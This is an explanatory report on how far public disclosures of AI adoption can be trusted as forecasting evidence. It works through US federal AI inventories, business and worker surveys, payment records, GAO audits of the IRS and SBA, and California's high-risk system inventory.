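# How Reliable Public Disclosures of AI Adoption Are as Evidence for Forecasting

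## What adoption disclosures are and what forecasters need from them

An adoption disclosure is a public statement by a government body, a company or a survey respondent about its own use of artificial intelligence (AI). Examples include a federal agency's published list of its AI systems and a shop owner's "yes" on a Census Bureau questionnaire. Economists and forecasters pool such statements to estimate how many organisations use AI and how fast that number is growing. They use these estimates to forecast other outcomes, such as when AI will show up in productivity figures or how many people a faulty or misused system could harm.

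*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of AI adoption ranging from 3% of US firms in a 2019 survey to 88% of organisations in a 2025 McKinsey survey. Real growth in adoption over those six years explains only part of the gap.

### Who discloses, and why

An inventory is a government body's published list of its AI systems or use cases, where a use case is one specific purpose for which an organisation uses AI. US federal agencies must compile inventories under the Advancing American AI Act, a 2020 executive order and a 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the agencies. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. It tells all other agencies to "err on the side of inclusion" when in doubt and does not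 let them withhold an entry from the public because it is embarrassing. Although reporting is required, the officials who compile the inventories gain little from finding every system, so forecasters should expect omissions as well as doubtful entries that agencies include under this rule.

Companies describe their use of AI to investors in annual reports and analyst calls, and to customers in advertising, usually without a set definition of adoption. Ramp, a US company that sells corporate payment cards and expense software, reports in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* that it reached "99.5% AI adoption" among its own employees, but does not specify whether that includes someone who opened a chatbot only once. Such a figure can be uninformative even if it isn't exaggerated. Some companies do exaggerate their use of AI to impress investors or customers, which is called AI washing.

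Some adoption disclosures are answers to surveys, from people who mostly have nothing to sell but may misread the question or not know the answer. The largest such survey of US firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (the Census business survey). The Bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses, split into six panels, and contacts each business every twelve weeks for a year. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) puts the response rate at around 10% from November 2025 to February 2026, when the survey included extra questions about AI, which still yielded some 117,000 businesses. The Atlanta Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, questions senior managers in its Survey of Business Uncertainty (the executive survey). It doesn't pay them, and its staff verify who they are, because paid online panels of executives can attract large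 numbers of impostors. In the Real-Time Population Survey (the worker survey), academic economists ask a few thousand individuals whether they use generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images.

AI companies can count conversations and payment companies can count purchases from records they already keep for business. Ramp's *Business Spending Report* (2026) uses card and bill payments by more than 70,000 US businesses. In July 2026, 55.7% of them paid for AI, compared with 21.6% in the Census Bureau's figures on the same chart. Such records don't depend on respondents' memory or on how they interpret a question. But payment records don't include free chatbot accounts, and Ramp's customers are not a representative sample of American businesses. In *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a review of the available data, Goldschlag warns that such records cannot be used to estimate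 national rates without reweighting, and that a company may stop publishing them when doing so is no longer profitable. Ramp's report also ends with a page on how much money Ramp saves its customers.

### Four things that "adoption" can mean

The loosest meaning of adoption is any use at all. The Census Bureau uses this meaning when it asks whether a business used AI in any of its business functions in the last two weeks. In early May 2026, 19.8% of all firms and 39.7% of those in the information sector answered yes, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). A yes can mean very different things. Goldschlag imagines one business whose workers need AI to make what it sells and another that has only automated its customer service. He says both perhaps "use" AI, but clearly not in the same way.

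Deployment is narrower: it covers only AI in actual operation, not AI that is planned, piloted or retired. Federal inventories help identify it because OMB has agencies mark each use case as pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired. But all four stages appear in the same list, and a system stays on it for one more year after an agency switches it off. A forecaster who counts every row therefore includes some systems that are not running yet and some that have been shut down.

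Breadth is the number of an organisation's functions or tasks that involve AI, and it is usually small. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing.

Intensity is the amount of use, in hours, messages or money. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen 2026), reports that 40.7% of respondents in the November 2025 worker survey used generative AI at work, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives in four countries and found that more than two thirds use AI themselves, for an average of an hour and a half a week. They acknowledge that their headline figure, 69% of firms, measures whether firms use AI but not how intensively.

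Spending on AI is even more uneven than time spent using it. *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that US executives surveyed in March 2026 expected to spend an average of $2,068 per employee that year, weighted by employment. More than half of the firms expected to spend $200 or less, while the top tenth planned to spend at least $2,800. The gap is wider among Ramp's customers, where the median adopter spends $11.95 per employee a month and the top 1% spend more than $7,400, about 600 times as much. Ramp's 55.7% adoption rate counts all of these adopters equally. Ramp has since shifted its index towards intensity because, it says, the share of businesses using AI is "rapidly approaching 100%". That claim seems inconsistent with its own figure, but the reasoning is sound, because a yes-or-no measure stops changing once nearly every business has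 adopted AI.

Two hypothetical firms show how much the meanings of "adoption" can differ. A building contractor with sixty staff has bought no AI, but its engineers draft letters with a free chatbot, and one site is trying out a scheduling tool. An insurer with five thousand staff runs AI software that scores every incoming claim, but hardly anyone outside the claims department uses AI.

| Meaning of adoption | Building contractor | Insurer |
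|---|---|---|
| Any use | Yes, through its engineers | Yes |
| Deployment in operation | No, only a trial | Yes |
| Breadth | Letters, plus the trial | Claims only |
| Intensity | A few hours a week per engineer | Every claim, but few staff hours |

The contractor would look like an adopter in a survey of its engineers but would not appear in payment records. Most of the insurer's employees would truthfully say they don't use AI themselves. Real firms show similar mismatches. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of US firms used AI in a business function in the winter of 2025–26, while workers used it for their tasks in 23% of firms, and each kind of use sometimes occurred without the other.

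### A simple model of a reported count

Whatever the meaning, three quantities make up a reported number. Call the true number of AI systems (or users, or firms) *N*. The reporting rate *r* is the share of them that the disclosure includes. Some entries do not belong there at all, such as a spreadsheet formula that an official has labelled AI; call their number *F*. The reported count *R* is then:

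*R* = *r* × *N* + *F*

The undercount is the shortfall when *r* is below 100%. One common cause is embedded AI, meaning AI inside ordinary software or a contractor's service, which the user may not know is there.

If we ignore *F* for now, the ratio of the reported counts in two years equals the ratio of the reporting rates times the ratio of the true numbers. For example, a hypothetical government has 1,000 AI systems and lists 40% of them. A year later it has 1,200 systems and lists 60%. The published count rises from 400 to 720, an increase of 80% (1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8), although the number of systems grew by only 20%. Most of the reported growth comes from the government listing a larger share of its systems.

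Entries that do not qualify also affect reported growth. If each list also held 100 of them, the counts would be 500 and 820, and reported growth would be 64%. If the government had removed all 100 before the second list, the count would have risen from 500 to 720, or 44%. True growth is 20% in every case.

The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy research group, counted more than 1,700 use cases in the 2024 federal inventories, up 200% in a year, and presented the rise as a leap in transparency. The model can't show how much of this tripling came from growth in actual use and how much from a higher reporting rate, since it has one equation and at least two unknowns. It does set limits, because no agency can report more than 100% of its use cases. If agencies listed half of their use cases in 2023, and few entries were spurious, actual use must have grown by at least 50%. If they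 listed a third or less, the whole increase could come from agencies listing use cases they already had. The same goes for a jump in a single agency's list, such as NASA's. To say more, a forecaster needs an estimate of the reporting rate from outside the inventory, for instance from an auditor who identifies AI systems from contracts and news reports and checks how many are on the list.

The model also works for survey shares, but a changed question can alter what *N* stands for. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about any business function, and the reported share of firms using AI jumped from 10% to 17%. Statisticians call this a series break, because figures from before and after it are not comparable. Definitional drift is a more gradual change in meaning, as people come to call more (or fewer) of their tools AI,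 and it has no specific date to mark on a chart.

### Level, growth and ranking

A forecaster may want to learn from a disclosure the current level of AI use, its rate of growth, or how sectors, agencies or countries rank by use. The level helps in estimating how many people a failure could reach, and the ranking helps in guessing where effects will appear first.

Sometimes forecasters have to predict the disclosure itself. For example, a 2025 question on Metaculus, a site where volunteers predict future events, is "What percentage of business leaders will describe their deployment of AI as 'mature' in ..." Answering it requires predicting how much leaders will exaggerate as well as how far they will have deployed AI. For forecasts of actual use, reporting errors matter in different ways.

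If a source always misses the same fraction of what it counts, its totals are too low but its growth rate is correct. A list that always holds half of the systems still doubles when the number of systems doubles. The undercount still distorts forecasts that extrapolate a share, because a share cannot exceed 100%. Suppose that 60% of firms use AI and a survey catches half of them, so the published figure is 30%. The published share could more than triple before reaching 100%, while the true share can rise by two thirds at most. Adoption curves flatten as they near their ceiling, so a forecaster who fits such a curve to the published figures, with the ceiling at 100%, will predict the flattening much too late.

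An undercount that changes over time distorts both the level and the growth of measured adoption, as in the example of the 1,000 systems. Surveys of managers may have this problem. Allen notes that soon after chatbots became popular, firms worried about security had a motive to play down their use, whereas senior leaders now may feel pressure to report AI as an efficiency measure. If he is right, the reporting rate has risen and published figures overstate growth. He considers the size of the effect an open question.

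Rankings can be wrong when the undercount differs between groups. If agency A runs 100 AI systems and lists 90% of them, while agency B runs 200 and lists 40%, A publishes 90 entries and B publishes 80, so A ranks higher with half as many systems. Unequal reporting can also distort growth in the combined total, even if each agency keeps listing the same share of its systems. If B doubles its systems to 400 and A stays at 100, the true total rises 67%, from 300 to 500, but the published total rises 47%, from 170 to 250.

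Surveys of workers find higher AI adoption in the United States than in Europe, but surveys of firms find the reverse. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the reversal among firms to the survey questions, because the main European survey covered uses such as marketing, while the American one had asked only about producing goods or services.

Still, a ranking can be right even when errors make the levels unreliable. The software developer Willison (2026) charted the Census figures by firm size in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, and firms with at least 250 employees rank first under both the old wording (roughly 13% in September 2025) and the new (40.7% in October 2026). In Allen's comparison of five large industries, professional services and finance lead in both the Census business survey (about 33% and 30%) and the worker survey (62%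 and 63%). A forecaster can be fairly confident that these two industries are ahead, but much less confident about how far. Even the ranking rests on two sets of self-reports, and bankers may be more willing than builders to call a tool AI.

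## How the US government counts its AI systems

President Trump ordered federal agencies to list their uses of AI in December 2020, and Congress later wrote the requirement into law in the Advancing American AI Act. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a think-tank study of the inventories, Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI when he returned to office in 2025 but kept the inventories. An OMB memorandum confirmed the requirement that April. The detailed instructions have changed more than the requirement itself, and those changes explain a good part of the growth in the reported totals.

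### What agencies must list

Each entry is one use case. An agency can list a use case before any software runs, because OMB counts designing, developing or buying AI as well as using it. The agency must also list AI that a contractor supplies and AI embedded in other software. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) excludes no system for being too simple, but it does exclude software that only follows rules written by people.

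Each entry has one of four stages. Pre-deployment means the agency is still developing or buying the AI. A pilot is a limited test. Deployed means the agency actively authorises or uses the AI, so a tool that staff may use could count as deployed even if few of them use it. Retired means the agency listed the use case the year before and has since stopped developing or using it.

A use case can appear in the totals for two years without ever going into operation, because "retired" covers abandoned projects as well as systems that once ran. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) listed MARS, a tool for checking whether IT incident reports pointed to a risk to patients, as "initiated" in 2024 and as retired in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026).

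Agencies can skip individual entries for 20 common uses of AI, most of them features of ordinary office software. They include writing first drafts, summarising long reports, generating code, transcribing meetings, sorting email and unlocking phones by facial recognition. OMB allows this because it considers listing every instance of AI in commercial software impractical. An agency instead certifies that it has such a use and reports it once, however many offices rely on it. It must still make a full entry if the use is high-impact, the government's term for AI that is the main basis for a decision with serious effects on people. Agencies publish these collective reports as separate lists. The Department of Energy's list, on its *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* page, gives estimated licence counts by category, which are better evidence of how many people could be using AI than the number of entries.

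OMB did not offer agencies this shortcut in 2024. It asked them to list commercial tools individually and to mark entries that relied solely on off-the-shelf or free products. Other things being equal, the 2025 total is therefore lower than it would have been under the 2024 rules. The size of the difference is unclear because not all agencies took the shortcut. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* found 102 individual entries that run on a version of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

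The largest exclusion is the Department of Defense. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said at a think-tank event in June 2026 that 1.5 million of its personnel were using AI tools, up from 80,000 in December 2025 (Fortune, 2026). That is about 43% of its staff. The department doesn't have to publish an inventory, so none of this use adds an entry to the federal total, and no one can check Michael's numbers against an inventory. OMB also exempts the intelligence agencies and AI in any agency's national security systems, such as those that handle intelligence or control weapons.

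OMB narrowed its exclusion for research between 2024 and 2025. In 2024 it excluded research and development unless the AI significantly influenced decisions about individuals or the agency had an approved agreement to move it into operation. In 2025 it excluded only basic and applied research and added another exception, requiring agencies to list research meant to develop a particular AI application for their own use. For example, an agency could leave a prototype its scientists were building for colleagues off its 2024 list but had to include it in 2025.

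Agencies may withhold an entry from the public if publishing it would conflict with the law or government-wide policy, for example if the Freedom of Information Act exempts the material. If only some details are sensitive, they must publish the rest, and they can't withhold a use just because it is internal. FedScoop, a federal technology news site, reported that OMB compiled its combined list from inventories that agencies had posted publicly. The total therefore probably omits any use that an agency withheld entirely. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register built from OMB's file, shows 24 entries with details withheld, 15 of them from NASA.

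### Two totals for 2024

OMB released the combined 2025 inventory in April 2026, after a 43-day government shutdown had pushed the agencies' deadline back to late January. It has 3,611 entries. Government Executive and Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reported a rise of 105% in a year, whereas FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* put it at nearly 70% and Brookings at 69%. All four calculations are correct, but they use different baselines.

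In December 2024, FedScoop reported that OMB had published a list of 1,757 entries from 37 agencies. Several agencies had missed the deadline, and OMB kept adding entries as they arrived. By January 23, 2025, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* had 2,133 entries from 41 agencies. The 105% figure compares a finished list with the unfinished December one, so it wrongly includes 376 late entries in the growth for 2025.

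| Reporting year | Entries | Agencies | Rise over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 710 | 21 | |
| 2024, first release | 1,757 | 37 | 147% |
| 2024, updated | 2,133 | 41 | 200% |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 41 or 56 | 105% or 69% |

Forecasters should use the updated total, 2,133. FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting* gave the same figure in July 2025, so there can have been few late entries left to add. Writers who don't know that there are two totals sometimes mix them up. CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) describes 3,611 as more than double 2,133, but double 2,133 is 4,266. The Federation of American Scientists reported a 200% rise for the previous year, which fits the updated total, but gave the number of entries as "more than 1,700".

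Sources also disagree on the number of agencies in 2025. Brookings and AI Analytics, which both worked from the entries, count 41, while Government Executive and Global Government Forum give 56. None explains the gap. OMB requires even agencies without any AI to notify it, and an agency whose only AI is on the list of 20 common uses files a collective report instead of individual entries. The 56 therefore probably includes agencies that submitted something but listed no use case.

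The number of reporting agencies was 41 in both 2024 and 2025, but some of the agencies changed. Brookings found nine that reported for the first time in 2025, so about as many must have dropped out. One that dropped out is probably the US Agency for International Development, which listed 137 uses in 2024 and closed in 2025.

Most of the 3,611 entries are not AI systems in operation. AI Analytics counts 1,040 as deployed, 440 as pilots, 1,479 as pre-deployment and 314 as retired, which leaves 338 without a stage. Global Government Forum's count of 1,818 "deployed or piloted" apparently includes those 338, since it exceeds AI Analytics' total of 1,480 for the two stages by exactly that number. Depending on what the 338 are, between 1,040 and 1,378 use cases (29% to 38% of the list) were in operation.

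Journalists often describe every inventory entry as an active system. Government Executive does so for all 447 entries from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), though CDO Magazine reports that only around 255 were deployed or on trial. GovCIO Media's *VA Expands AI Footprint With 367 Use Cases Across Enterprise* does the same for VA's 367 entries. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, 138 of those were deployed, 21 were in pilots, 136 were in pre-deployment and 72 had been retired.

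The distinction between listed uses and uses in operation matters even more for measuring growth. Nextgov/FCW found that the VA's list grew 62% in a year, from 227 entries to 367, while the number of uses in operation grew 6%, from 130 to 138. A forecaster estimating how many veterans an AI failure could affect would want the number in operation.

### NASA, the Energy Department and research

NASA listed 18 use cases in 2024 and 425 in 2025, more than any other agency except HHS. A NASA spokeswoman, Jennifer Dooren, told FedScoop that there had been no major change in the agency's strategy or actual use. She attributed the increase to changed reporting requirements and feedback on the 2024 submission, and said that the new list included research and development uses that NASA had not reported before. This is only the agency's own account, but it is credible because the administration was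 pressing agencies to use more AI, which gave NASA a reason to present the increase as real growth.

Her explanation also fits the change in OMB's research rule. NASA writes on its *AI Inventory* page that many of the activities it submitted were in formulation or still in development.

NASA supplied 407 of the 1,478 additional entries, more than a quarter. Without NASA, the federal total rose by 51%, from 2,115 to 3,186, instead of by 69%. FedScoop found that NASA's entries also made science the most common type of use in the whole inventory, so a forecaster could easily mistake a change in NASA's reporting for a government-wide turn towards AI in science.

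Even the longer list may be missing a system that NASA relies on. In November 2025, NASA staff built an AI agent called Holy Grail, which searches ten kinds of data for evidence on whether a mission is ready to fly. They used it for Artemis II, the crewed flight around the Moon in April 2026. According to FedScoop's *From space photography to mission readiness, NASA turns to AI*, the inventory that NASA updated on May 14 had no entry containing "Holy Grail" or "Luna", the platform the agent runs on. NASA may have listed the agent under a different name or description. But the platform was heavily used, processing about 19 billion tokens (the small units of text that language models process) in six weeks.

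The Energy Department's list quadrupled in 2023 to about 180 entries, roughly 130 of them from a single laboratory. The department credited clearer White House guidance on what to disclose, according to OrangeSlices AI's *Increase in Energy’s reported AI uses reflects ‘enhanced’ guidance from White House*. The guidance concerned what counts as research. The list then fell to 79 entries in 2024 and rose to 340 in 2025. A forecaster who expected another quadrupling after 2023 would have predicted about 720 entries for 2024, about nine times the actual number. The department is unlikely to have more than halved its use of AI in one year and then quadrupled it in the next. FedScoop gives no reason for the 2025 jump, which coincided with OMB's narrower exclusion for research.

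Outside NASA and the Energy Department, the number of entries rose 40%, from 2,036 to 2,846.

Brookings concludes that large agencies are scaling up AI faster than smaller ones, and suggests that differences in mission and resources may be responsible. From 2024 to 2025, the average large agency went from 114 entries to 211 (up 85%), and the average midsize agency from 32 to 48 (up 50%). NASA and the Energy Department, which appears to be in the midsize group, raise these growth rates, but large agencies' counts still grew faster without them. Without NASA, the average for the other 12 large agencies rose from about 122 to about 193, or 58%. Without the Energy Department's 340 entries, the other 16 midsize agencies averaged about 30 in 2025, no more than the whole group's average of 32 a year earlier.

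### What one entry stands for

Entries vary widely in size. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that in 2025 more than three quarters of the major agencies reported deploying at least one big-name chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, according to FedScoop. Such a chatbot may be a single entry, or none if the agency reports its uses collectively. VA's list gives one entry each to REACH VET, a model that has been identifying the 0.1% of veterans at highest risk of suicide since 2017, and to a clinical AI agent still in pre-deployment. HHS warned readers of its 2024 list that use cases "come in various sizes". Agencies also decide for themselves what counts as one use, so the same product can appear in one row or several.

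Agencies keep revising their lists after publication. OMB encourages this, and in 2026 it required changes to reflect an April deadline for managing the risks of high-impact AI. The Environmental Protection Agency's page for its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* gives February 10, 2026 as the date of first release and has files dated April 7 and May 4.

These revisions can be large enough to change a growth rate. A Washington Post headline from February, reproduced in Ben's Bites' *How the US government is adopting AI*, listed 420 entries for NASA (425 by April), 398 for HHS (447), 325 for Energy (340), 295 for Justice (314) and 205 for Homeland Security (238). The combined total was 7% higher in April, though the newspaper may have counted a little differently. If the whole government's list had also been 7% shorter in February, a forecaster working then would have calculated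 annual growth of about 58% instead of 69%.

It's also hard to follow a single use case from one year to the next. Agencies are supposed to give each one a permanent ID, but not all of them do, and OMB lets them delete the ID column from the public version. The combined lists for 2023 and 2024 left the IDs out. Brookings therefore matched entries by agency and name, which makes a renamed use case look as if one ended and another began. It could pair a little over 1,000 of the 2,133 entries from 2024 with entries from 2025. For the other half or so, outsiders can't easily tell whether the agency stopped the use, renamed it or only removed the entry.

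FedScoop reported that the FBI's use of Rekognition, Amazon's image-recognition software, was on the 2023 list but not on the Justice Department's 2024 list. In its 2024 instructions, OMB told agencies to keep discontinued uses on the list and mark them as no longer in use, but allowed them to remove uses that no longer met the criteria for inclusion.

Brookings notes that the use cases also leave out any AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting unit that Trump launched in early 2025 and Elon Musk led. Brookings gives no estimate of how much there was. Since DOGE did not exist in 2024, the omission makes growth between the two years look smaller than it was.

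### How much of the growth is real

In January 2025 Clare Martorana, the federal government's chief information officer, treated the longer list as evidence of greater use, writing in *AI in Action* that agencies had "more than doubled their AI use in the last year" (Martorana, 2025). Valerie Wirtschafter, the Brookings fellow who analysed the 2025 inventory, was more cautious. When FedScoop asked her whether the latest rise came from better reporting or from new uses, she said it was "probably both and also NASA."

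The best evidence of real growth concerns generative AI. In *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, compared the 2023 and 2024 lists of 11 agencies. Total entries rose from 571 to 1,110, and generative AI entries rose from 32 to 282, accounting for 250 of the 539 additional entries. Because the tools were new, agencies can't have had hundreds of old generative systems they had neglected to report, though some of the 250 may have been in use but unlisted in 2023.

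The growth in HHS's list in 2025 evidently did not come only from early-stage projects. In 2024 HHS had 104 use cases in operation and 35 in "implementation and assessment", 139 in total. A year later it had around 255 deployed or on trial, a rise of 83%, while its whole list grew by 65%. The comparison is rough because the stage names changed between the two years. FedScoop found that agencies across the government also reported more uses in operation.

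The number of participating agencies is weaker evidence of AI adoption than it seems. Agencies have had to report since 2020, so one that first reported in 2025 may have just begun to use AI or just begun to comply. The number rose from 21 in 2023 to 41 in 2025, and 26 agencies lengthened their lists in the last year. Brookings sees the wider participation as a sign of growing awareness of AI's potential. Small agencies hardly affect the total number of entries, since the 11 that reported in 2025 listed only 60 combined.

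The 40% rise outside NASA and the Energy Department would all be real growth if those agencies had reported a constant share of their systems, but it would all be better reporting if that share had risen from 50% to 70%. Real growth could also have exceeded 40%, because agencies moved some commercial tools into the collective reports and an agency with 137 entries shut down. Growth can also differ widely between agencies, as the number of deployed systems was nearly flat at VA and rose fast at HHS.

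## What audits of government inventories found

An auditor who finds an AI system that an agency should have listed but didn't has proved an undercount, but measuring it is harder. Suppose an agency lists 100 systems and an auditor finds ten more. The agency reported at most 91% of its systems (100 out of 110), but the true figure could be 70% or 30%, because nobody knows how many other systems the auditor missed. Finding no omissions doesn't prove that a list is complete either, since the auditor may have looked in the wrong places.

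To estimate the reporting rate, an auditor would have to search for systems without using the list, then check how many of them are on it. If she reads contracts, interviews staff and finds 50 systems, 30 of which are among the agency's 100 entries, the reporting rate is about 60% and the agency probably has around 167 systems. This only works if the systems she finds are typical. Well-known systems are easier to find and probably more likely to be on the list, which would make the estimated rate too high. Auditors also tend to search where they already suspect a gap, which would make it too low.

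None of the auditors of US inventories discussed below worked this way. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) mostly checks inventory entries against the rules for compiling them, and asks officials about particular systems it suspects are missing.

### Faults in the early federal lists

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined the AI inventories that large civilian agencies had sent to OMB for fiscal year 2022. Of 23 agencies, 20 had submitted one, with 1,241 entries in total. Of these entries, 228 (18%) were in production, 516 were planned, and 346 had no stage listed. The remaining 151 had answers that weren't options on the form, such as "exploratory" or, from the Department of Veterans Affairs, "FDA approved". Even if all 346 entries with no stage were in production, the total in production would have been 574, less than half of the entries.

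The auditors found complete information in only five of the 20 inventories, those of Education, Justice, Social Security, the National Science Foundation and the government's personnel office. Those five had 19 entries in total. The other 15 inventories, which held more than 98% of the entries, all had gaps or errors.

Many entries did not belong in the inventories. The rules at the time excluded research and development, but nine agencies included 277 research uses, more than a fifth of the total. The State Department later removed 15 entries because they weren't AI, and four agencies had listed some uses twice. In the model *R* = *r* × *N* + *F*, the audit gave a good estimate of *F*, the number of entries that do not qualify, but no estimate of *r*, the reporting rate, because the auditors checked the listed uses and did not search for missing ones. When the Small Business Administration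 (SBA) told them it had no AI uses, they recorded a zero in their table, which a later audit showed to be wrong.

The 2022 figures also change how the later growth looks. NASA, one of the nine agencies that had wrongly included research, had 390 entries in 2022, 18 in 2024 and 425 in 2025, so its 2025 jump returned its list to about its earlier length. Across all agencies, 888 of the 1,241 entries from 2022 were made public, compared with a public total of 710 in 2023. Measured from 2023, the federal list grew about 126% a year up to 2025. Measured from the 888 public entries in 2022, it grew about 60% a year, because 2023 was a low point. Neither rate measures actual use.

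### Systems missing at the IRS

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines a single agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), in more depth. Over nearly two years, the auditors compared the IRS's inventories from 2022 to 2025, checked them for blanks and inconsistent dates, and interviewed the officials responsible for systems that seemed to be missing. They also had access to the internal inventory, which outsiders cannot see.

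The IRS's internal inventory listed 126 active AI uses in June 2025, 77 of them still in development. The IRS had marked 65 of the 126 as too sensitive to publish or as research exempt from public reporting. In December 2024, it had published 49 uses when its internal list had 107. The rules allow agencies to withhold such entries, but a forecaster who counted only the public ones would have missed more than half of the uses the IRS knew about.

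Some uses were missing even from the internal list. One was the AI that a contractor, ID.me, uses to verify taxpayers' identities, partly from biometric data. IRS officials told the auditors they hadn't known ID.me was using AI. IRS criminal investigators also hadn't listed any of the several AI tools, supplied by contractors, that gather online information for building cases. They said they planned to submit seven more uses.

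Adding those seven to the 126 puts the internal reporting rate at 95% at most. The true rate is probably well below that, because about 80% of the listed uses involve contractors to some extent, and a procurement official told the auditors that the IRS had not examined thousands of contracting documents for AI.

The audit allows a rough estimate of a past reporting rate. The IRS's first public list, in August 2022, had ten entries. GAO found 43 other uses that the IRS had started before then but did not add to its internal inventory until 2023 or later. The list therefore covered at most 19% of the IRS's uses at the time (10 of at least 53). The rate for uses that the IRS had to publish was probably higher, because some of the 43 may have been sensitive or exempt research, and the rules on which technologies count have changed since.

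These late entries make a large difference to the growth rate:

| Comparison | Start | End | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public list with latest internal list | 10 (August 2022) | 126 (June 2025) | 12.6 times |
| Public list with public list | 10 (August 2022) | 49 (December 2024) | 4.9 times |
| All uses known to have started by the first date | 53 (August 2022) | 126 (June 2025) | 2.4 times |

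The first row, the comparison in the audit's own summary, works out to growth of about 145% a year, and the third row to about 36%. Start dates on the 2025 list provide a cross-check. The IRS began 84 of the 126 uses after June 2022, so 42 were older, which implies that the number tripled in three years, or grew 44% a year. That is probably somewhat too high, because the list covers only active uses and so omits any that the IRS had in 2022 but has since dropped. The IRS can also be slow to list new uses, which would make the estimate too low. It began work on a tool for spotting insider threats in November 2022 but didn't list it until June 2025. Still, real growth was probably much closer to threefold than twelvefold.

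The auditors also found at least one fault in 62 entries. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly 10% lacked a status or a stage, which a forecaster would need to tell running systems from planned ones. A few entries combined several uses. One covered a model that the IRS had built to select tax returns for research audits. Two other units now also use it to pick returns for enforcement. GAO thought the IRS should list these uses separately so that officials can weigh the risks of each. IRS officials disagreed because all three had a similar goal. Either convention would work for counting if agencies applied it consistently, but if the IRS adopts GAO's view, its list will grow without any new AI.

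### No list at the Small Business Administration

GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* (2026) reports that the US Small Business Administration published no AI inventory for any year from 2021 to 2024. For the first three years, officials believed they had nothing to report, but the agency had adopted a machine-learning tool in 2021 to prevent fraud in its pandemic loan programmes. Officials said they had overlooked the tool because they hadn't asked about AI outside the office of the chief information officer.

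In 2024 the Small Business Administration (SBA) asked the whole agency about its AI uses and compiled an internal list of 21 at various stages. It announced on its website that it would publish an inventory by December, but did not. Officials couldn't tell GAO's auditors why, or whether the SBA had sent the list to the Office of Management and Budget. Nobody had documented the decisions, and the staff responsible had left. FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* adds that the SBA changed chief information officers several times early in President Trump's second term.

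In March 2025 the SBA paused all its AI uses for a review. It published its first inventory on March 12, 2026, about two months late. The inventory had seven entries, all with operational dates in 2025. Officials told GAO that the pause was still in effect and that none of the seven was close to full implementation or involved end users yet.

The SBA's public record therefore shows no AI use for the years in which the agency was using AI, and seven uses for a time when it had stopped. These numbers are too small next to the 3,611 entries in the federal total to have much effect on a government-wide forecast. But in a count of reporting agencies, the SBA would wrongly appear to have first adopted AI in 2025.

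### California's first answer was zero

A 2023 California law requires the California Department of Technology to compile an annual inventory of "high-risk automated decision systems". The department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) reported that 198 of the 204 state bodies asked in the first survey responded, and none reported a high-risk system.

By contrast, the second survey, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory*, published in June 2026, lists six systems in use, one in development and one discontinued trial. The prison system uses three of the six: a score that predicts the risk of rearrest, a tool that recommends sanctions for parole violations, and COMPAS, which assesses prisoners' needs to help plan their rehabilitation. California State University uses software that flags possible cheating in remote exams and software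 that detects AI-written essays. The state's employment department uses a tool that looks for fraud in unemployment claims.

Not all of these systems were new. Johnson reports in *California Admits Using High-Risk AI*, an article for the news site CalMatters, that the prison system has used COMPAS for at least a decade and that a fraud detection system at the employment department paused benefits for 600,000 people in late 2020. Both departments had answered the first survey, as had most campuses of the university. The first survey therefore missed every high-risk system despite its excellent response rate. A high response rate shows only that officials returned the form, though forecasters often take it as a sign of quality.

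The technology department credits the fuller list to a more thorough evaluation of the answers, including meetings with agencies, according to Johnson. This can only be part of the explanation, because the department says it met with agencies that had already reported a high-risk system, to clarify and confirm their answers. Such meetings can confirm or remove an entry, but they can't find a system at an agency that reported none. Something else must have led the prison system and the others to answer differently, perhaps clearer instructions or the press coverage of the first report, in which CalMatters had pointed out prominent systems that were missing. Of the 175 agencies that responded to the second survey, ten initially reported a high-risk system, and the department describes no check on the other 165.

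The definition leaves agencies a lot of room to exclude systems. A system counts only if it produces a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, that assists or replaces a person's discretionary decision and materially affects people. The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect. The law excludes databases and any other "compilation of data", along with tools like spam filters and calculators. An official can argue that a system's output is too complex, that staff make the real decision, or that the system only assembles data.

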